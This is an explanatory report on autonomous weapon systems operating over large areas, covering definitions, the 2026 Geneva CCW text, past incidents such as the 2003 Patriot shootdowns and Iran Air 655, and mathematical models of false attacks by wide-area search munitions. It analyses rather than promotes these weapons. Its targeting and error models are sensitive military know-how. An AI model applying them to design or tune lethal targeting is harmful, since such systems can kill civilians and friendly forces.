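# Should an AI system control lethal weapons over a large area? The arguments and the proposed conditions

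## What is machine control of weapons over an area?

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. An engagement is one use of force against one target. These weapons need not be new or sophisticated. Lundgren and Wood (2026) point out in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the usual definition includes missile interceptors, missiles that home on enemy radar and even landmines, which have all existed for decades.

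The present dispute is about letting such a system operate over a large area. A commander activates it over a city district, a strait or a stretch of front line. For the next several hours it searches that area and fires on whatever matches its target description, without a person approving each attack. Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether any state should allow this, and under what conditions. They meet under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus. Their working body on the subject is the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE).

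The weapon carries a target profile, which is a set of sensor readings, such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar signal, that the system treats as a target. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), the central problem is that the user cannot determine in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where, because a strike depends on a general profile and on whatever the sensors happen to pick up. The commander knows only what kind of thing the system will attack and inside which boundary.

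### The steps of an attack

Armed forces divide an attack into stages, and their doctrines differ in the details. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) condenses several published doctrines into four phases: setting the goals of the campaign, choosing targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate in the mission phase. The mission and assessment phases together consist of six steps, which are easiest to follow with an example, such as a system that hunts tanks along a road.

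First, the system's sensors detect an object that stands out from the background. Software then identifies the object by comparing the readings with the profile for a tank. If several objects match, the system selects one by a rule its makers wrote, perhaps the nearest or the clearest match. The next step is the decision to use force against this tank at this moment. The weapon then fires, and a person or a machine assesses whether the shot destroyed the target and whether another is needed.

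With an ordinary remotely piloted drone, a person does most of these steps, though software may help with the finding. An autonomous weapon does everything from finding to firing, but nothing inside it corresponds to the decision as a separate act. Once it has selected an object, it fires if the object matches the target profile closely enough, lies inside the permitted boundary and falls within the time window. People made the decision earlier and in general form, when they approved the profile, drew the boundary and activated the weapon. Blanchard and Bruun make a similar point in their model of doctrine, where force is used in the third phase but the decision to use it can originate in the first or second. Much of the disagreement about these weapons is over whether a decision in that general form is good enough.

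Either people or the weapon can assess the result of an attack. When a munition destroys itself in the attack, any assessment is left to people who check afterwards. A gun that tracks its target by radar and keeps firing until the target breaks up also automates this step.

### Approval, override and full autonomy

The debate keeps returning to three arrangements between person and machine. Under human approval (soldiers say that the person is "in the loop"), someone must authorise each engagement before it happens. Under human override ("on the loop"), the system fires unless a supervising person stops it. Under full autonomy ("out of the loop"), nobody supervises the engagements, either because no one is watching or because no working link connects the weapon to anyone who could intervene. Much of the military interest in full autonomy comes from the possibility of losing that link. The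 Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of the US Congress, states that such weapons are expected to be used where communications are degraded or cut off.

Approval and override differ in what happens when the supervisor does nothing. If the supervisor is too distracted, overloaded or slow to respond, a system that needs approval does not fire, but a system with an override does. The same hardware can often run in either mode, so the label depends as much on how a unit uses the weapon on a given day as on the weapon itself.

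On the usual definition, a weapon can be autonomous even if a person can override it. The US Department of Defense, as Lundgren and Wood quote it, includes systems whose operators can step in, provided that the system can select and engage targets without them. Some definitions have been much narrower. In its 2017 doctrine, the United Kingdom reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", and stated that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood object that such a definition serves a political aim by excluding almost every weapon. They have a point, and the British defence ministry has since softened its wording. This report uses the broader definition because it covers the weapons that people are arguing about.

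Many states and campaigners want a standard called meaningful human control. Roughly, it means that people must understand what the weapon does, foresee its effects and be able to limit them. There is dispute over how much people must understand and how tight the limits must be.

### Software that recommends and software that fires

A decision-support system recommends targets to people but does not fire. It may sort surveillance data, forecast where enemy troops will move or propose which building to strike with which bomb. Blanchard and Bruun find that such systems are used in several phases of targeting, while autonomous weapons are used in only one. They cite reports that Israel has used decision-support systems in Gaza and that both sides have used them in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

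The two kinds of system also fail differently. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a tractor for a tank can attack it without anyone reviewing the decision. When a decision-support system makes the same mistake, it causes harm only if a person acts on it. That person is a real safeguard if they have the time and information to disagree. However, Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output too readily, can reduce the person to a passive approver. An officer who confirms one recommendation after another with no means of checking them is formally in the loop, but the attacks are much the same as if the software fired by itself. The distinction also blurs when a unit loads a decision-support system's output into an autonomous weapon as its target list.

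### Three designs

Machine control over an area can take quite different physical forms, and three of them cover most of what people have in mind.

The oldest form of machine control is a fixed defence around a point, such as a ship or a base. A radar scans the surrounding air. When an object appears, a computer calculates its speed and path, and if the path leads to the defended point and the speed matches that of a missile or shell, the system fires. It does so without human approval because time is short. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds, and the defence needs part of that time for its own shot.

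In a second design, the weapon goes out to look for its target. The typical example is a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. An operator marks a box on a map and launches the aircraft, which flies a search pattern over the box while software compares camera or radar data with the target profile. If they match, the aircraft dives and explodes. An aircraft that flies at 100 kilometres an hour, scans a strip half a kilometre wide and has fuel for two hours can search 100 square kilometres, and traffic on the ground keeps moving during the search.

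The third design is software that assigns targets to many weapons. It combines data from sensors along a front into one list of targets, lists the guns, missiles and drones within reach, and works out which weapon should attack which target. Engineers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. In its textbook form, each target has a value, each weapon has a probability of destroying each target, and the program finds the allocation that minimises the total expected value of the surviving targets. A target worth 10, attacked by two weapons that each have a 60 per cent chance of destroying it, adds 10 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 1.6 to that total. The calculation accounts for civilians near the target only if the programmers include a term or a constraint for them. If an officer has to approve each assignment, the software is a decision-support system. If its orders go straight to launchers that fire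 on receipt, the software and the launchers together make up one autonomous weapon spread across the front.

### What counts as large

An area of operation is the space within which the system may search and fire. In this report, an area is large when people cannot know in advance everything the system will encounter there, regardless of the area's physical size. A few city blocks at noon may therefore count as large, while a hundred square kilometres of empty sea in winter may count as small.

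Geographic area is one of four measures of scale, along with how long the system stays active, how many engagements it may carry out and what types of target it may attack. Diplomats in Geneva have worked with much the same list. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, the GGE's report called on states to limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. Stop Killer Robots (2025), an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, commented on a later draft that included limits on all four.

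| Measure | Fixed defence around a point | Munition that searches an area | Software that assigns targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | The air and sea around one site | The search box, limited by speed and fuel | Wherever the connected sensors and weapons reach |
| Duration | Possibly weeks on watch, with seconds per attack | Minutes to hours | As long as the network runs |
| Engagements | As many as the ammunition allows | Usually one per munition, many if a unit launches a swarm | As many as the connected weapons can deliver |
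| Types of target | Usually narrow: fast incoming objects | One or a few profiles, such as vehicles or radars | Any mix that the lists contain |

A system can be small on one measure and large on another. The point defence covers little ground, but if a crew leaves it switched on for a month, it will eventually encounter aircraft that nobody expected when they set it up. A searching munition covers more ground the longer it flies. The assignment software is large mainly in the number of attacks, since one activation can set off hundreds.

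Type of target is the least obvious measure, because it depends on what a sensor can detect about an object. Lawyers distinguish objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, from objects that are military only through their use, purpose or location. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then goes back to carrying passengers before the strike. The bus looks the same on both trips, so its shape and heat pattern do not show whether it is a military objective at the time of the strike. A profile for tanks can be wrong about whether an object is a tank, but a tank is military regardless of its current use. Profiles that represent people raise further difficulties, because a soldier who is surrendering or wounded may look to a sensor much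 like one who is still fighting.

### The definition agreed in Geneva

In September 2026 the GGE finished three years of work on a text about these weapons. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, said the text was adopted on Friday 4 September, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) says the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. The two dates may both be right, because the chair had proposed that evening to stop the clock. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that the treaty's 128 member states had agreed on a non-binding document. In November they gave the group two more years but did not decide whether binding rules should follow.

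Lundgren and Wood quote paragraph 25 of the text, which defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life as the result, and "without intervention by a human being operating the system". An earlier version listed only selecting and engaging. Whether to add "identify" became one of the most debated issues of a week of talks in 2025, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter that follows the negotiations. Adding it can only narrow the definition, because a weapon must perform every listed function to qualify.

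Drafters also had to decide whether the weapon must be a single machine. The Congressional Research Service primer describes an "onboard" weapon, which fits a loitering munition much better than a network of launchers. The December draft of the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025) instead describes a "functionally integrated combination of one or more weapons and technological components". Under that wording, the definition includes the software that assigns targets if its orders fire the weapons directly.

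Before the adoption, the chair read out the understandings on which the group had proceeded. The only public wording available is an automatic United Nations transcript, which is not an official record, but the two main points are clear. One is that paragraph 25 depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for or its primary function. The group had considered proposals to use those criteria but did not adopt them. It seems to follow that a manufacturer cannot take a weapon out of the category by calling it an anti-vehicle system, and that a stop button does not take it out either if the weapon can operate without the person holding the button.

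Lundgren and Wood find this wording far too broad. Many systems that only attack objects are still "capable of" causing a death, for instance when debris from an intercepted missile falls on a town. They are right about the wording, but how much it matters depends on the rules that states attach to the category, because defining a category does not in itself prohibit anything. The broad wording also has the advantage that nobody has to prove what a designer intended.

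The chair also said that a "specific group of targets" means a group that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular enemy formation. A weapon that determines what to attack within a class of targets is still an autonomous weapon. Suppose that staff officers watch a column of twelve vehicles on a video feed and send munitions against that column. They have chosen a specific group. If they instead send the same munitions into the valley with a profile for armoured vehicles, they have chosen a class, and the machine picks the targets within it. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* shows why this distinction matters to lawyers. Establishing that mobile rocket launchers are military objects does not establish whether the object a sensor has just detected is a launcher or an ice-cream van.

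This distinction is clear in writing but will be harder to maintain in the field. A column moves, splits up and mixes with other traffic. Unless the weapon keeps it in view throughout, the software has to find it again by matching a profile, which in practice means targeting a class again rather than a specific group. Not every state accepted the paragraph as a fixed definition, either. Turkey stated for the record that it regards the wording as descriptive and without prejudice to future understandings, and that references to human control elsewhere in the text should not require constant direct control of a weapon.

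### The duties that apply to every attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already governs these weapons. Three of its duties come up often. Distinction requires attackers to target only combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions require attackers to do what is feasible to spare civilians, including checking that the target is military and calling off the attack if it turns out not to be. These duties bind states and the people who plan, order and carry out attacks. A machine has no legal duties, so a commander who activates a system over a district at noon is still bound by all three duties when it strikes at 4 p.m.

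## Where do machines already fire on their own, and what has gone wrong?

Machines have fired on their own since the Second World War, when American engineers invented the Mark 56, an automatic air defence system. In *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a 2017 study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Boulanin and Verbruggen counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences. They found that nearly all the weapons then in service that could find and attack targets without a person were defensive. Crews supervised these weapons and were meant to let them fire automatically only when a human could not react in time. The only offensive type was the loitering munition.

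### Defences around ships, bases and vehicles

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that protects a ship against missiles in the last moments of their approach. Like other point defences, it selects targets by their path and speed, and the crew can adjust the speed limits. Guns of this kind seldom have equipment for checking whether an aircraft is friendly, so they rely almost entirely on movement.

The naval version can also attack fast boats, but Centurion, the version that guards bases on land, can attack only incoming projectiles. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute the difference mainly to the greater risk on land of hitting the wrong thing. They assume crews normally operate such guns with a human able to override them, but armed forces publish little about their rules.

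Aegis, the combat system on many American warships, combines radar, computers and missiles and can both defend and attack. Crews reserve its fully automatic mode for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. The land-based Patriot missile system defends a wider region against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot needs human approval to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless the crew overrides it.

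Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had dealt with Patriot for more than 35 years when he wrote *Patriot Wars*. He reports that a contractor's engineer told him the automatic mode's firing logic came from Safeguard, a system built to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where very little else flies. Patriot works lower down, in airspace full of aircraft, and the army at first told units not to use the automatic mode. That changed in the Gulf War of 1991, when crews switched it on against Iraqi Scud missiles.

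The least supervised machines protect single vehicles. An active protection system on a tank detects an incoming rocket and fires at it in a fraction of a second. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an estimate that a system that reacts in 300 milliseconds can stop a typical anti-tank missile only if the enemy launches it from at least 400 metres away. No person could approve or supervise a shot that fast, although the crew can switch the system off. Israel used one such system, Trophy, in Gaza in 2014, reportedly without civilian casualties. The American military delayed buying such systems for years, partly because their explosive rounds could hurt people nearby.

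### Guns that guard a perimeter

Robotic sentry guns are rarer but more central to the dispute because they target people. Boulanin and Verbruggen found only three models, two from South Korea and one from Israel. The SGR-A1, which Samsung completed in 2006, monitors a perimeter with daylight and infrared cameras and detects people by their heat and movement. It can reportedly recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender, but it cannot tell a soldier from a civilian. When it detects someone, it alerts an operator, who warns the person through the gun's audio equipment and then decides whether to shoot.

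According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, South Korea never fielded the SGR-A1 in the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas, since the 1953 armistice forbids weapons there. Some news reports had placed it in the zone. The army tried it out in Afghanistan and Iraq and had retired it by 2017.

The other South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, can detect a person 3 kilometres away by day and 2.2 kilometres at night. Its maker, DODAAM, originally designed it to carry out the whole attack by itself. Prospective buyers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards, so the company added modes for human approval and human override. DODAAM says that every customer has chosen the approval mode. There is only the company's word for this, but the episode does show armed forces declining an autonomous mode they could have bought.

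### Weapons that search

In the 1980s the United States had the Tomahawk anti-ship missile, which looked for its own target. Its operators sent it to an area of sea instead of aiming it at a particular ship. The newer British Dual-Mode Brimstone missile does something similar on land. Before launch the operator marks out the ground it may search and has to judge whether civilians or friendly troops might be there. The missile then uses high-resolution radar to look for armoured vehicles, and reportedly rejects buses, cars and buildings. In this mode nobody controls it after launch, although operators can choose to guide it with a laser instead.

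Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, stays in the air much longer. It flies to a preset area, searches for signals from enemy air defence radars and dives on a radar when it finds one. Boulanin and Verbruggen say the newest version, Harpy NG, can loiter for nine hours. The original Harpy has no mode for human approval, but its successors do, and operators seem to prefer that mode for valuable targets such as armoured vehicles. In that mode, they watch a camera picture and can call off the dive until a few seconds before impact.

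The human role can therefore change with the target, even for the same weapon. Azerbaijan used the Harop, another successor of the Harpy, against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh in April 2016. It hit artillery, air defences, a runway and a bus full of volunteers, reportedly with an operator in the loop each time. If so, the attack on the bus is poor evidence that a machine can recognise a military bus.

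Germany, Britain and the United States all began developing loitering munitions that would attack on their own, but gave up before fielding one, partly because of cost, technical problems and unease about the autonomy. The US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon it could not control at all times.

| System | What it may attack | Area | Time | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | Incoming missiles and aircraft; fast boats | Close around one ship | As long as the crew leaves it on | Probably override |
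| Aegis, fully automatic mode | Anti-ship cruise missiles | Air around the ship | During an attack on the ship | Override |
| Patriot | Ballistic missiles, anti-radar missiles, aircraft | The region around the battery | As long as the crew leaves it on | Approval or override, by mode |
| SGR-A1 | People | A fixed perimeter | Continuous watch | An operator decides |
| Super aEgis II | People | Up to 3 km around the gun | Continuous watch | Approval, according to its maker |
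| Tomahawk anti-ship missile | Ships | A stretch of sea | One flight | None in the choice of ship |
| Dual-Mode Brimstone | Armoured vehicles | A preset search area | One flight | None after launch, unless guided by laser |
| Harpy | Air defence radars | A preset search area | Up to nine hours (Harpy NG) | None after launch; newer versions also allow approval |

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

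The best-documented failures involve Patriot. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003 its missiles destroyed two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, local time, the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun to descend from about 18,000 feet. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles picked it up on their radar.

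The Patriot computer classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because its track met the computer's criteria for one. Those criteria were broad enough to cover the many missiles of this type available around the world. The board thought they should have been much tighter and based on what Iraq was known to have. On their screen, the crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Their missile killed the pilot and navigator, named in the Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

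Two separate faults caused the missing answer. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had failed, most likely because it lost power without warning the aircrew. The battery had not loaded the codes for the simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used in Iraq. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and the crew had no wider picture of the air traffic around them. The board lists "autonomous" operation among the causes, but it uses the word to mean a battery working without its own links to headquarters. If the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as the aircraft's flight path changed.

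*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18 whose pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died near Karbala on 2 April. There are two conflicting accounts of how it happened. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) gives Central Command's version. One Patriot battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which also marked it as a missile. A second battery, nearer the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. Each report made the batteries and the centre more confident that the jet was a missile. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

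Hawley, whose laboratory the army asked to examine the human side of the accidents, gives a different account. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby. A battery could then stay in automatic mode without firing until someone returned a launcher to "ready", which gave commanders another chance to check the target. On 2 April, electromagnetic interference between radars produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer in charge at the battalion ordered the launchers to ready. He only wanted to prepare, and he either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, so when the interceptor's seeker switched on near the predicted point, it found the F/A-18.

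According to Central Command, people ordered the launch because they believed what their screens showed. Hawley wrote that nobody decided to fire, and that a safeguard commanders had added ten days earlier set off the launch. He had inside knowledge, though he was writing fourteen years later and had argued against the automatic mode since the early 1990s. The published summary does not explain how the operators mistook a plane for a much faster missile, so it cannot settle which account is right. The British inquiry states that the Patriot crew launched the missile that hit the Tornado. A machine therefore fired without anyone intending it in at most one of the two shootdowns.

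Both accidents have to be weighed against Patriot's successes. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Department of Defense, found that Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. None of the missiles hurt anyone in the coalition. Over the same 30 days, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some 60 Patriot units.

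The error rate is tiny per flight but alarming per engagement. Two aircraft lost in 41,000 flights is about one in 20,000, which is the risk to a pilot on one flight. But Hawley counts eleven engagements in all, and two of them, or 18 per cent, were against friendly aircraft. That figure shows how far a commander could trust a decision to shoot. The rates differ so much because friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. When so many of the objects in view are harmless, a noticeable share of even a very accurate classifier's alarms will be false.

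The Defense Science Board drew much the same lesson. It described Patriot's operating protocol as "largely automatic", which suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit for a sky full of friendly aircraft, and it recommended more control by operators. Within months, an army briefing had also recommended running the system manually, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). In the briefing, the army admitted that earlier exercises had already shown too few aircraft being positively identified. By then, after White's death, the Air Force had taken away the batteries' authority to fire even in self-defence, and they launched nothing more in that war.

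### Iran Air 655 and other human decisions

Fifteen years earlier the cruiser USS Vincennes had shot down a civilian airliner in the Persian Gulf, killing far more people. The ship had the Aegis combat system, but its captain made the decision to fire.

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian boats when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that also served Iran's air force. Admiral Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explains how the crew misidentified the airliner in a review included in the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988). A sailor queried the aircraft's transponder, read a code that Iranian F-14 fighters used, and reported an F-14. The airliner was not sending that code. The sailor had left the equipment pointed at the range of the airport, where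 it may have picked up another aircraft. One officer suggested that the plane might be a commercial flight, but no one else in the control room disputed the identification.

The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings and kept coming. When it was between 15 and 12 miles away, a crew member began to report that it was descending, as an attacker might, but it was actually climbing. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide after learning of the aircraft, and he gave the order to fire. Two missiles struck the airliner about nine miles from the ship, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*. The same paper's *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reports that 290 people died.

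Aegis had measured the altitude correctly. Rear Admiral Fogarty, who led the investigation, wrote that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" may have played a major role. Crowe added that Aegis could not identify types of aircraft and that nobody had ever claimed it could. He also thought the false altitude report probably did not determine Rogers's decision, given everything else that pointed to an attack. But Crowe was judging his own service. He laid the principal blame on Iran and found that Rogers had acted reasonably.

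People who favour machine control sometimes cite the Vincennes, which is fair evidence that human control doesn't guarantee a good decision but weaker evidence that a machine would have spared the airliner. A weapon restricted to objects that fly like cruise missiles might well have ignored a slow, climbing Airbus. But Patriot's computer classified a Tornado returning to base as a missile because the profile it used to identify missiles was too broad. Whether a machine spares an aircraft therefore depends on the target profile that people write for it.

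Warship crews still make this kind of mistake. On 21 December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s over the Red Sea after its crew mistook them for Houthi anti-ship missiles. Seck describes the navy's investigation in *Five minutes of chaos*. The first jet's two crew members ejected just before the missile reached it, and the second missile passed a plane's length or two behind its target. The ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system had been failing for weeks without proper repair. The data link between ships and aircraft had been down for about three hours that evening, and the crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. The watch officer gave no order to stop until almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

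For both the Gettysburg and the Patriot battery in Kuwait, IFF (identification friend or foe) did not work, the unit lacked full information about its own side's flights, and the object on the screen seemed to be heading straight for it. Those conditions misled a human crew in 2024 about as badly as they misled a computer and its crew in 2003. These cases don't allow a fair comparison of error rates, because nobody has counted how often people and machines in similar positions correctly held their fire.

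### Claims of attacks without approval

The most famous claim that an autonomous weapon has attacked people comes from Libya. A United Nations panel of experts reported that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition with rotors, may have autonomously attacked forces of the warlord Khalifa Haftar during his failed siege of Tripoli in 2020. Federico Borsari, writing for CEPA, an American think tank, found that the panel offered no evidence that the weapon had attacked autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, says the Kargu-2's software identifies and tracks targets but an operator has to order the attack. An engineer who worked on the weapon told Borsari the same in private.

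STM has an obvious interest in that answer, and an anonymous engineer is not independent confirmation. But the burden of proof is on those who say an autonomous weapon killed someone in Libya. Their claim remains unproven, and writers who present Libya as the first confirmed killing by an autonomous weapon go beyond the evidence.

The war in Ukraine has produced far more footage, but it is similarly hard to tell from the footage whether a weapon chose its own target. Loitering munitions and the small explosive drones that pilots fly by live video can both now use computer vision to lock on to a target and follow it until they hit. A drone is autonomous only if it selects the target without a pilot, but the last ten seconds of video look the same if a pilot chose the target and the software only completed the dive.

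Borsari saw no evidence that "self-learning" fully autonomous weapons were in use on any battlefield, but he counts a weapon as fully autonomous only if it changes its own rules. That definition excludes even the Harpy, which finds and attacks radars without supervision. It would also exclude a drone with fixed software that chose among the vehicles in a search area. He was writing soon after the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in late 2023, so his article does not cover the drones used in Ukraine in 2025 and 2026. Recognition software that can follow a tank could in principle also search for one, and pilots who lose their video link to jamming have a reason to want that capability.

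To establish that an attack was autonomous, an investigator would need the weapon's settings, its logs or testimony from the people who launched it. The Tornado inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and statements from British and American witnesses. A maker's brochure or a social media clip provides none of this evidence, and the same caution applies to claims about drones in Sudan. Such claims can be plausible even when it is unclear whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

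### From a point to a region

Some air defences already cover large areas. Russia's S-400 can reportedly track more than 300 objects and engage 36 of them at once, at distances of up to 250 kilometres. Israel's Iron Dome calculates where each incoming rocket will land and uses the result to decide whether to fire an interceptor. These systems reach farther than the older defences but fire at similar kinds of target.

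Golden Dome, the missile shield that the United States announced in 2025, is supposed to protect the whole country, but its targets are still missiles. The "drone wall" proposed for the European Union's eastern border would have to deal with small, slow objects in airspace that civilians also use, where speed and path are much less useful for identifying a target. A swarm of armed drones searching for targets on the ground would differ from existing defences more than either project. In 2017, Boulanin and Verbruggen knew of swarms only from research trials and thought that such weapons might need a new form of human command.

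The same study explains why success against missiles does not carry over easily to a search on land. Software for recognising targets has existed since the 1970s, but in 2017 its performance still dropped quickly as surroundings grew more cluttered or the weather worsened, though it has improved since. A ship's gun does not face this problem, because almost nothing except a missile flies straight at a warship at several hundred metres a second. Decades of service have tested autonomous fire against missiles, shells and radars, mostly close to what was being defended or inside an area that people had set beforehand. There is very little verified evidence of either success or failure for weapons that pick their own targets across a wide area where civilians live.

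## Why does the size of the area matter?

There is so little combat evidence that we have to calculate how often a weapon that searches a wide area would go wrong. Engineers at the US Air Force Institute of Technology developed a method for this in the early 2000s while studying wide-area search munitions, which work much like loitering munitions.

### The munition behind the method

The first weapon of this kind was LOCAAS, the Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, which Lockheed Martin developed for the American military. According to *Scaling up wide-area-search-munition teams* (2009), it could fly for up to 30 minutes on a turbojet and had a laser radar with recognition software. It flew a preset pattern until it found a target or ran out of fuel.

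The programme's goals, listed on the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) website, included a search area of 50 square kilometres per munition, a price of about $33,000 each for 12,000 munitions, and few attacks on false targets. A fighter was to carry 16 munitions, enough to search 800 square kilometres.

Lockheed Martin reported five successful flights, one of them with a live warhead, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. At least one test had an operator in the loop. The programme was later cancelled, according to Military Periscope's *Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS)*, but the mathematics applies to any weapon that searches an area and fires on what it recognises.

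### How errors grow with area

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, models a battlefield containing objects that the software could mistake for targets, such as a lorry of roughly the right size and shape. Let α be the average number of these lookalikes per square kilometre, p the chance that the weapon mistakes one for a target, and A the area it searches in square kilometres. The area contains αA lookalikes on average, so the expected number of wrong attacks is pαA.

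To find the chance of at least one wrong attack, we can divide the area into many tiny patches, each of size dA. The chance that a patch produces no wrong attack is 1 − pα dA. If the lookalikes are independent, the chance that no patch produces one is the product of these terms, which approaches exp(−pαA) as the patches shrink. The chance of at least one wrong attack is therefore 1 − exp(−pαA).

Suppose, for illustration, that there is one lookalike per 20 square kilometres (α = 0.05) and that the weapon mistakes 2 per cent of them for targets (p = 0.02). A search of 100 square kilometres passes five lookalikes. The expected number of wrong attacks is 0.1, and the chance of at least one is 9.5 per cent. Over 10,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Lebanon, the same weapon passes 500 lookalikes and makes ten wrong attacks on average. To bring the average back to 0.1, p would have to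 fall a hundredfold, to 0.0002.

These totals apply to a weapon that can keep firing, or to many munitions that share the work. A single munition destroys itself in its first attack, so it can make only one mistake. A munition that has dived on a lorry can no longer hit a tank, so the military has its own reason to care about errors. For one target somewhere in the area, Jacques calculates the munition's chance of reaching it without first attacking something else as (1 − exp(−pαA)) / pαA. In a search of 50 square kilometres, that chance is 79 per cent if the weapon makes one wrong attack per 100 square kilometres, but only 20 per cent if it makes one per 10. Jacques reports that earlier analyses had found that the rate of false attacks was the most critical factor in whether these munitions succeed.

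### Why scarce targets matter too

If the example also includes one real target per 1,000 square kilometres, and the weapon recognises 90 per cent of them, it attacks 0.0009 real targets and 0.001 lookalikes per square kilometre. About 53 per cent of its attacks (0.001 / 0.0019) are then on lookalikes.

| Area searched (km²) | Expected wrong attacks | Chance of at least one | Expected correct attacks | Wrong share |
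|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.09 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.9 | 53% |
| 10,000 | 10 | over 99.9% | 9 | 53% |

The share of attacks that are wrong is the same in every row because a larger area increases wrong and correct attacks in proportion. *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) derives a formula with the same property for targets and lookalikes scattered at random. The weapon in the example attacks only 2 per cent of lookalikes, but most of its attacks are wrong because lookalikes outnumber targets by 50 to one. Patriot had the same problem in 2003, when it operated among many friendly aircraft. With ten times as many real targets, the wrong share would drop to 10 per cent, but the weapon would still make ten wrong attacks over 10,000 square kilometres.

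A larger area therefore leads to more errors, and scarcer targets make errors a larger share of strikes. The two often happen together because planners start with the area where they expect the enemy to be, so expanding it tends to add ground where targets are scarcer.

Kish and colleagues analyse a case of this kind, in which a munition searches for one target whose position the planners know only roughly. It spirals outwards to ten times the standard deviation of their estimate. At its best setting, it hits the target 61.5 per cent of the time and something else 38.5 per cent of the time. If the planners cap the chance of a wrong attack at 20 per cent and keep one setting for the whole flight, the chance of hitting the target falls to about 6 per cent. Under the same cap, the munition does much better if it can switch off its sensor once it is far from the centre, which in effect reduces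 the area it searches.

### The cost of a stricter setting

Engineers can make the software more selective by raising the threshold at which an object counts as a match for the target profile. The weapon then makes fewer wrong attacks but also passes over more real targets.

Kish and colleagues describe the trade-off with a curve. If r is the share of real targets that the weapon recognises, then p = r / (c − (c − 1)r), where c is the quality of the sensor and its software. At c = 1 the weapon does no better than chance, and a higher c means fewer mistakes for the same r. The example above, with r = 0.9 and p = 0.02, requires c = 441, so it already assumes a much better sensor than the paper's own examples, which use c = 100.

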